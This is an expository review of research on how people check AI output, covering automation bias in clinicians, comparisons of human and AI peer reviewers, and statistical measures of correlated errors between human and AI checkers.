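Expertise gives some protection even against persuasive advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

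| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they got most of these cases wrong. The difference between the two columns overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt the radiologists' accuracy, because it also includes how much right suggestions helped.

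Another safeguard is for people to form a judgement before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and abandoned 23 answers that had been right. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases.

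All the physicians answered first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. A first judgement is also less useful when people know little about the question. Recchia's participants also answered before seeing the AI's answer, but those in the first experiment were right only 55% of the time, so they had little reason to defend their answers. Even so, recording first judgements lets an institution count how many right answers people gave up because of the AI, as Chanda and colleagues did.

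Third, evidence that exposes the error helps people catch it. Beck's participants could catch a misspelt number by comparing it with the table, and some of Recchia's participants caught the AI contradicting itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Pathologists can compare an AI's answer with what they see in the tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers found that a pathologist had lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those 120. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe. It didn't make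 it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change.

An AI's errors can be harder to catch when the AI also selects the evidence. In Chanda's study, physicians judged whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When they saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the errors that came with convincing sources may have been more plausible anyway. But an AI that finds its own sources can find a passage that seems to support its mistake, which leaves the physician with evidence for the wrong answer and none against it.

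An AI's explanations can fail to help people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm.

People don't always fully correct an error, even when they have clear evidence of it. In Goulas's study, teachers had a list of right and wrong answers that showed the mark was off by 3, but on average they left about half or more of the error uncorrected. Checkers also have to consider it their job to overrule the mark they are given.

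### Training and incentives

The experiments offer little support for rewarding people for accuracy, though institutions often hope that rewards or better training will solve these problems. Beck's bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect, although it was small and most people could expect not to win it. In Recchia's first experiment, some participants knew that they could earn £6 if an AI became much more accurate by imitating their way of questioning. These participants did no better than the others, and nobody earned the bonus.

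Recchia's second experiment offered much more money. The last 39 participants to join could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question. Participants who did not get the AI's research list were right 74% of the time, with or without the bonus. Those who did get the list were right 75% of the time with the bonus and 72% without it, but the researchers had also changed the instructions and did not assign the bonus at random. Participants offered the bonus still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing research. Money can make people try harder, but these participants had already spent 20 minutes on each question and often still couldn't tell which answer was right.

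Rewards can also work against the purpose of oversight. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more when they picked stronger performers, and nothing for being fair. An institution that wants people to correct discrimination has to decide how much performance it will give up for fairness, and tell them. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

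Whether training helps is less settled because few of these experiments tested it. Goulas and colleagues recommend that teachers learn to recognise bias and common AI errors, but they did not train anyone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI when they are trained to use it. But doctors could benefit more by accepting more of the AI's correct answers, without getting better at catching its errors.

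Brief instruction has had disappointing results. Recchia's first group learned several techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking the AI about each answer separately, but did no better than the AI alone. Beck's participants completed a tutorial and had the rules in front of them, but most still missed the errors that depended on those rules. The radiologists' results suggest that training would probably have to teach the subject itself, which takes years and gives only partial protection.

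It may be easier to change the task. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create extra work for the person who flags it. This would remove the reluctance to flag errors that they measured, but might also bring back the false alarms that the extra work had discouraged. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

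The professionals complained that they rarely learn whether they or the AI were right. An institution can collect some of this information by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work, as Beck and colleagues propose for future experiments. It could then tell people which errors they missed and which correct answers they rejected. The planted cases should include errors that take expertise to spot, because someone who catches every swapped digit may still miss most of the errors that depend on understanding the rules.

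## Where human and AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Knowing the subject helps a person catch an AI's errors, but people are unlikely to catch errors they would make themselves. Researchers studying peer review have mostly measured how often human and AI reviewers raise the same criticisms, which is easier than measuring how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure shared mistakes directly in experiments with known answers, but few of these experiments involve reviewing.

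### Criticisms of 82 papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of human and AI criticisms. The researchers recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human reviews were the ones the journals had obtained for the first version of each paper. For the AI reviews, the researchers gave the same manuscripts, along with any supplementary files and code, to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could raise up to five criticisms per paper.

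The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. The scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one was important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Importance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
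| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers by giving them a reason to leave out minor points; human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms on average. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the best human's in 48.6% of cases.

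About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and the scientists rated 82% of these as correct. But even together, the AI reviewers raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and 59% of the ones that were correct, important and well supported. They often criticised the same part of the paper as a human reviewer but for a different reason.

The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and reading code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism said reading code takes too long to do regularly.

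Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis, but researchers at CERN keep these internally and nobody expects them in a paper. Other common complaints were that the AI reviewers demanded too much, repeated each other, or were vague. They also listed things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-pollution study ignored a known bias in its data, although the study included an equation to correct it.

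The researchers go too far in saying that human reviewers don't share these weaknesses. Human reviewers also complain about omissions that aren't there, one of the seven faults on the checklist by Wang and colleagues. The study did not sort complaints about human reviewers in the same way, so it cannot show which weaknesses are unique to AI.

The study is also less reliable about individual criticisms than about averages. For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms, and the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. But they considered nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. This makes it hard to tell which criticisms were mistakes, let alone whether people and AI made the same ones.

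### Mixed panels and all-AI panels

Kim and colleagues also compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each of the 65,704 pairs matched, meaning that both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with 5% from a human and an AI reviewer and 21% from two AI reviewers.

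Review length explains part of the gap between 3% and 21%. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match (25%). If they make the same nine criticisms, 9 of the 81 pairs match (11%). The human reviews were about twice as long as the AI reviews, so their rate would have been lower even if the human reviewers had repeated each other as much as the AI reviewers did.

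The researchers' simulated panels give a fairer comparison. For 53 papers, they combined the existing reviews into panels of three and counted the criticisms that only one member had raised:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by one reviewer only | Of these, correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
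| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

On the all-human panel, 45% of criticisms were each made by only one reviewer, compared with 24% on the all-AI panel. Replacing one human with an AI did not reduce the number of useful, distinct criticisms, because the AI noticed things the two remaining humans had missed. It also gave authors fewer weak criticisms to read. But a second or third AI mostly repeated the first, so the all-AI panel's criticisms were less varied than the all-human panel's.

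The last column exaggerates this loss because it leaves out every useful criticism that two or more reviewers made. If all three AIs found a serious flaw, the authors would hear about it, but it would not be counted here. If two or three reviewers made each repeated criticism, the all-AI panel gave authors roughly 4 or 5 distinct useful criticisms per paper, and the all-human panel gave 6 to 8. The all-AI panel still comes last, but probably not by as much as 1.8 against 3.9 suggests. Allowing each AI more than five criticisms might narrow the gap further.

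The repetition occurred even though the three AI reviewers came from different companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel could therefore make their errors more alike.

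Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 remove criticisms that it considered weak. On the all-human panel, this removed nearly two thirds of the weak criticisms but reduced the number of useful, distinct ones from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper. An editor who used AI to filter human reviews this way would lose about half of what each reviewer uniquely contributed.

### AI reviews compared with paid expert reviews

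King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. They took 124 manuscripts and 134 reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. It ranked them overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, communication and sources, and rated each review from 0 to 10. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner.

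GPT-5.5 might be biased toward AI-written text, so three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each without knowing which review the AI wrote. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI style or compared only reviews of similar length.

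The editors had not read the manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). They could judge whether a review looked useful but not whether it was accurate. A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found 5.5% of the AI assessments wrong, compared with 15.9% of the human ones.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found AI reviewers less accurate than the best humans. King and Worthington used a newer model and different human reviewers, which may explain the difference. Their audit was also narrower. Checking a review against the manuscript can reveal that the reviewer misread it, but not that a request is unreasonable by the standards of the field. Such requests were the most common AI weakness that Kim and colleagues found.

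In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) raises other objections, arguing that the papers included little qualitative research, that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and that a language model produced the areas for comparison. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) instead describes those areas as rapidPeer's own.

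King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, with different results. In one, on 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, on 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Both results could be true, since a review can score well on quality while making the same points as other reviews.

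For the same reason, higher average quality doesn't show that AI makes different errors from people. Suppose a paper contains 100 flaws, of which an AI finds 80 and a human referee finds 60. The AI review would score higher whichever flaws the referee found. But if the referee's 60 are all among the AI's 80, the referee adds nothing, while if they include all 20 that the AI missed, the two together find every flaw.

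### Agreement on which papers to publish

The cardiology study *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often human and AI reviewers are wrong together. It compared reviewers' recommendations with the journal's final decisions. The AI reviews, from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, matched the decision 68% of the time, and so did the human reviews. If their mismatches had been unrelated, human and AI reviewers should have agreed with each other about 56% of the time, but they agreed 87% of the time.

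A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the human and AI reviewers both went against the journal's decision in about 26% of comparisons, compared with 10% expected by chance. Two human reviewers of the same paper both went against it about 22% of the time. An AI reviewer was therefore no better than a second human at catching recommendations that differed from the final decision.

However, some of the reviewers who disagreed with the journal may have been right, because all 40 papers were eventually published, including the 20 that this journal rejected. The researchers also counted every recommendation other than rejection as favouring publication, which made it easier for reviewers to agree.

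The results differ from those of Kim and colleagues partly because reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. An AI reviewer may give authors new comments but give the editor little independent evidence about whether to accept the paper.

Human and AI verdicts sometimes differ widely. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* examined 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology-related journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting only 2%. The human reviewers may have been too harsh or the models too lenient, but they clearly did not share a bias.

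### Biases that models share with people

Language models learn from text written by people and can pick up their prejudices. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested this in *Wisdom from Diversity* by giving 18 models a task that people had done in an earlier experiment. Participants rated how likely news headlines were to be real. Some headlines were real, and others were altered versions in which two groups, such as men and women, had been swapped. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3.

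Every model was more accurate than the average person, who was right 55% of the time. But models and people both found positive headlines more believable when they were about white people than when they were about African Americans. Abels and Lenaerts then combined the ratings of people, models or both in groups of eight. They first took a simple average, and then used a method that learned whose ratings to trust for each type of headline. The bias figures below are for real headlines, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the two groups:

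| Group of eight | Bias with simple average | Accuracy with simple average | Bias with learned weights | Accuracy with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.17 | 61% | 0.08 | 75% |
| Models | 0.24 | 65% | 0.14 | 70% |
| Mixed | 0.21 | 64% | 0.05 | 78% |

Mixed groups of people and models that used a simple average were less biased than the models alone but more biased than the people alone. Averaging could not cancel out the biases because people and models were biased in the same direction.

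The learned weights worked much better, and the mixed groups then had the least bias. Most of the improvement came from the weights, since they cut bias by about half even in all-human groups. But the researchers needed headlines with known answers to learn the weights. A conference could plant factual errors in papers to learn which reviewers to trust on factual errors, but it could not do the same for novelty.

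Abels and Lenaerts also measured how much participants' errors overlapped, using a number called Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

Q is 0 if the errors are unrelated and approaches 1 as two participants increasingly get the same headlines wrong. Suppose two people judge 100 headlines. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 20, only the first is right on 15, and only the second is right on the other 15. Then Q = (1,000 − 225) / (1,000 + 225) = 0.63. The average Q was 0.39 for people, 0.86 for models and 0.55 for mixed groups.

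This comes close to directly measuring how much human and AI errors overlap. But the last figure describes mixed groups as a whole, not one person compared with one model. The models are also far behind current ones, and judging headlines is a different task from reviewing research.

Models also show biases unrelated to social groups. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and many smaller ones. The researchers used 220 scenarios and varied the wording and the amount of detail. On average, the models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. Larger models tended to be less biased. More detail reduced most of the biases, but made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to their character instead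 of their circumstances.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable. In one of the paper's illustrations, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one wearing overalls and the other smart clothes. Choosing the person in smart clothes as the therapist counts as bias, though it is probably the better guess. The study also did not give the same scenarios to people, so it shows that models have the same types of bias as people, but not that they are biased in the same cases.

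Newer models also make mistakes similar to people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B make the same types of reasoning errors as people, though the order of the problems affects the models less. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem can make people and models fail in similar ways, and that different models make very similar errors.

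### Errors that people and models do not share

Other tasks are hard for people but easy for current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave people and 18 models questions with known answers. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning, at 76–77%, and best on questions about images, at 84%. Models did best on mathematics, at 98%, and worst on images, at 83%. The percentages cover different sets of questions, so only their order can be compared.

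In the study, models did no better on the questions that more people solved. They scored 89% on questions that all four human participants solved and 93% on those that only three solved. If people and models found the same questions hard, the first score should have been higher. But this evidence is limited, because the researchers had written the questions to make models fail and had removed every question that fewer than three people solved. The removed questions probably included many that models would also have failed.

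This result may differ from that of the headline experiment because the errors were of different kinds. In the exam, nearly all of people's wrong answers were mistakes on questions with no flaws, such as errors of deduction that a model rarely makes. Judging the headlines depended partly on beliefs about social groups, which people learn from their society and models learn from that society's writing.

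If this explanation is right, AI is most useful for catching slips such as a miscalculated average, and less useful for catching a referee who favours famous universities, because it may favour them too. King and Worthington cite research suggesting that AI reviewers can unfairly favour authors because of their institution, seniority or fame.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have used ground truth to measure how often human reviewers and current AI models make the same mistakes on the same work. The AAAI researchers planted errors in papers but did not ask human referees to find them. Kim and colleagues had human reviews but no complete list of each paper's flaws, so they couldn't count the ones that everybody missed.

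Researchers can estimate that number from the overlap between reviewers, but only if they assume that the reviewers miss flaws independently. Suppose human reviewers find 30 flaws and an AI finds 20, including 10 of the same ones. The AI found a third of the flaws that people found. If it also found a third of those that people missed, there are 60 flaws in total, including 20 that neither found. But if the flaws that people miss are harder for the AI too, and it found only a sixth of them, there are 90 in total, including 50 that neither found. The estimate therefore depends on how correlated the reviewers' errors are, which is what researchers want to know.

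Planting errors in papers would avoid this assumption. A conference could give the same altered papers to human referees and an AI, then record whether both, one or neither found each error. People should write at least some of the errors. The conference should also count false alarms, because the referees and the AI can raise the same ones.

Matched cases would do the same for bias if the referees and the AI judged the same pairs. An AI that favours the famous university in the same pairs as the referees do is unlikely to detect their bias.

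## Why agreement between two checkers can be misleading

Institutions that use two checkers usually look harder at cases where the two disagree. When both accept a claim, it tends to go through without further review, so a mistake that both have made is unlikely to be found. Consistency between the two phases of Wang and colleagues' design therefore doesn't by itself justify high confidence. How much confidence agreement justifies depends on how often each checker is wrong and how often they are wrong about the same things.

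### The false-agreement rate

False agreement occurs when two checkers both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens from three numbers. All of them concern only claims that are in fact false:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ | Share of false claims that checker 1 accepts |
| p₂ | Share of false claims that checker 2 accepts |
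| ρ (rho) | Correlation between their errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated, positive if the checkers tend to accept the same false claims |
| FA | Share of false claims that both accept |

To derive the formula, give each checker a score of 1 for accepting a false claim and 0 for rejecting it. The average of checker 1's scores is p₁, and the average of checker 2's is p₂. If we multiply the two scores for each claim, the product is 1 only when both checkers are wrong, so the average product is FA. The covariance of the scores is the average product minus the product of the averages, or FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and scores of 0 and 1 with an average of p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

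FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The error rates also set limits on FA:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because the number of false claims that both checkers accept cannot exceed the number that the more accurate one accepts. The lower limit is zero unless the checkers are very inaccurate. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, at least 30% of false claims must be accepted by both.

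A second checker is useful for exposing the mistakes of the first by disagreeing. The share of the more accurate checker's errors that the other exposes is

exposure = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose two checkers examine 1,000 false claims. One accepts 100 of them (10%) and the other accepts 50 (5%).

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | FA | Share of the better checker's errors exposed |
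|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 5% | 0% |

Each checker's accuracy is the same in every row, so an institution that tests them separately cannot tell which row applies. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors makes false agreement about five times as common as it would be if the errors were unrelated. The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example, because the less accurate checker makes 50 errors that the other does not.

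An inaccurate second checker can be as useful as an accurate one if its errors are unrelated to the first checker's. Exposure is then 1 minus the second checker's error rate. A second checker that accepts half of all false claims would expose 50% of the first checker's errors, almost as many as the one in the table that accepts only 10% but has a correlation of 0.3. It might also reject many true claims, which the formula doesn't account for. Still, replacing a checker with a more accurate one may achieve little if the new one makes the same mistakes as the other checker.

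### A test that needs no correct answers

Calculating FA requires claims that the tester knows to be false. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that finds some false agreements without them. The tester pairs each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one of their pairs, the first claim is that 61 is less than 72, and the second is that it is greater. Each checker judges the two claims separately, and can respond in four ways:

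| False claim | True claim | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | A contradiction |
| Accepts | Rejects | A consistent answer, which is wrong |
| Rejects | Accepts | A consistent answer, which is right |
| Rejects | Rejects | A contradiction, but no false claim accepted |

A checker that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, even if the tester doesn't know which. If both checkers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the false-agreement rate cannot be lower.

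The test misses errors that both checkers make consistently. If both say that 61 is greater than 72 and deny that it is less, neither has contradicted itself. A tester who doesn't know the answer sees them agree completely, just as they would if both were right.

Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs. Both checkers accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The false-agreement rate is 10%, but the test detects only 6%. Suppose there are 90 pairs in which both checkers accept at least one of the same claims, including those 6. In the other 84, the claim they both accept could be true or false. The tester therefore knows only that the rate is between 6% and 90%, and the researchers prove that the verdicts alone cannot narrow this range.

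A low result is not reassuring, because a checker trained to give consistent answers will rarely contradict itself, however often it is wrong. The test also depends on having exactly one true claim in each pair. For example, "The treatment helps patients" and "The treatment harms patients" could both be false. If both claims in a pair were true, two checkers who rightly accepted both would appear to share an error.

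The test would be harder to use on people. Someone who has just accepted one claim is likely to notice that the next contradicts it, so the tester would have to leave time between the two claims, as with matched cases.

### What the test found in 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, from five families: Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J. The models judged claims from five datasets, covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, inferences from a text, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers compared the models in pairs on the same claims, but could run the complement test on only four of the datasets.

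Each model's verdict was measured in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to answering "yes" when asked if the claim was true. The other was the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on claims with known answers to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

The models answered "yes" too readily. Without adjustment, two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims on average. The researchers then raised the threshold for a "yes" until the models accepted as many claims as their probes did. This reduced false agreement to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

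The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The overlap in errors expected by chance was 5.4% for the probes and 9.3% for the models' answers. Correlation added about the same amount to each, 3.7 and 4.0 percentage points. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

With the adjusted threshold, the complement test detected 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For the probes, it detected 5% to 77%. The 5% came from reading comprehension, where both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 73% of false agreements.

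Using models from different families made little difference:

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | FA, same family | FA, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The two types of probe differ only in how they separate true claims from false ones. With both, errors were less correlated between models from different families, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. It rose because two families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed-family pairs.

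When the researchers left these models out, the rise disappeared, but the small gain with mass-mean probes remained. That gain was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Anyone choosing a second model would learn much more from testing the pair than from checking who developed the second model.

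The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they judged fixed claims instead of each other's work. Models that reason would probably make fewer errors, but the errors might still coincide. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that asking models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

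effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer counted as correct was only a majority opinion. But on another test, in which the models compared pairs of answers and the better one was already established, the panel was worth just 2.0 independent votes.

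A similar problem can occur when AI assesses pupils' work. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared how three models diagnosed pupils' mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. The human consensus may sometimes have been wrong, but we cannot tell when from the models' agreement with one another.

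### Measuring a person and an AI together

These figures describe pairs or panels of models and may not apply to a person paired with an AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found an error correlation of about 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models. However, the people were paid online raters, not referees or clinicians.

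The correlation between human and AI errors also varies between tasks. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that forecasting errors were strongly correlated in one set of questions and more modestly in another. The researchers tried to make the models' errors differ from people's with prompts that, for instance, asked for contrarian reasoning. Several prompts changed the correlation, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made it negative. A conference therefore has to measure the correlation for its own referees and AI.

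People may overvalue an AI's agreement even if they know it makes mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, in which someone treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has read the same test agrees. The doctor may count the test twice, once as their own evidence and once as the AI's.

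In the researchers' mathematical model, the harm depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the advice helps even people who ignore the overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than they would be without it, though a capable enough AI still helps. With high overlap, they never do better with the advice than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone.

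### Repeated checks under a shared bias

Checking the same judgement again may not reveal a shared error either. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a rater who has to pick the better of two chatbot answers and chooses the longer one, although it is worse. If the people or models checking this choice also favour long answers, they will approve it, and each approval will make it look more reliable.

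JABER is a method for deciding what to do after each check. It estimates the probabilities of two hidden states: whether the current label is right, and whether a shared bias is affecting the judgements. It then chooses one of five actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accept | The current label becomes final |
| Inspect | Another person or model judges whether the current label is right |
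| Relabel | Another person or model provides a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ |
| Arbitrate | A more reliable but more expensive judge provides the final label |
| Leave unresolved | The case ends without a label |

Each check costs money, and a wrong or missing label carries a penalty. JABER looks several steps ahead and picks the action with the lowest expected total cost.

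A simplified example shows why it has to consider both hidden states. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a label is right. Right labels pass 90% of inspections. Wrong labels normally pass 30%, but those that a shared bias favours pass 90%, just like right ones. The table shows the probability that the label is right after it passes several inspections in a row:

| Passes in a row | If no wrong labels have a shared bias behind them | If half of wrong labels do |
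|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 81.8% |
| Endless | 100% | 82.4% |

If the two checkers share no bias, the chance that a label is right and passes both checks is 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.567, and the chance that it is wrong and passes both is 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.027. A label that passes both checks therefore has a 0.567 / (0.567 + 0.027) = 95.5% chance of being right.

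If a shared bias favours half of the wrong labels, the chance that a label is wrong and passes twice is 0.15 × 0.9² + 0.15 × 0.3² = 0.135. This lowers the probability that a label which passes twice is right to 0.567 / (0.567 + 0.135) = 80.8%. Further inspections can rule out the other wrong labels, but the ones that the bias favours pass as often as right labels do, so the probability can never exceed 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%.

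Someone who ignored the bias would become far too confident that a label was right. If it passed nine out of ten inspections, they would calculate a 99.98% chance, when the true figure was still about 82%.

In JABER's own model, a shared bias can also favour a label that is right. Yang and colleagues consider a wrong label with a bias behind it that passes exactly as often as a right label without one. If inspections continue indefinitely, the estimated probability that this label is right settles at

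b₀(1 − r) / (b₀(1 − r) + (1 − b₀)r)

where b₀ is the initial probability that the label is right and r is the initial probability that the bias is present. With b₀ = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the result is 70%, so even endless inspections would leave the estimate where it began. If the pass rates differ slightly, inspections do provide some information, but it accumulates slowly.

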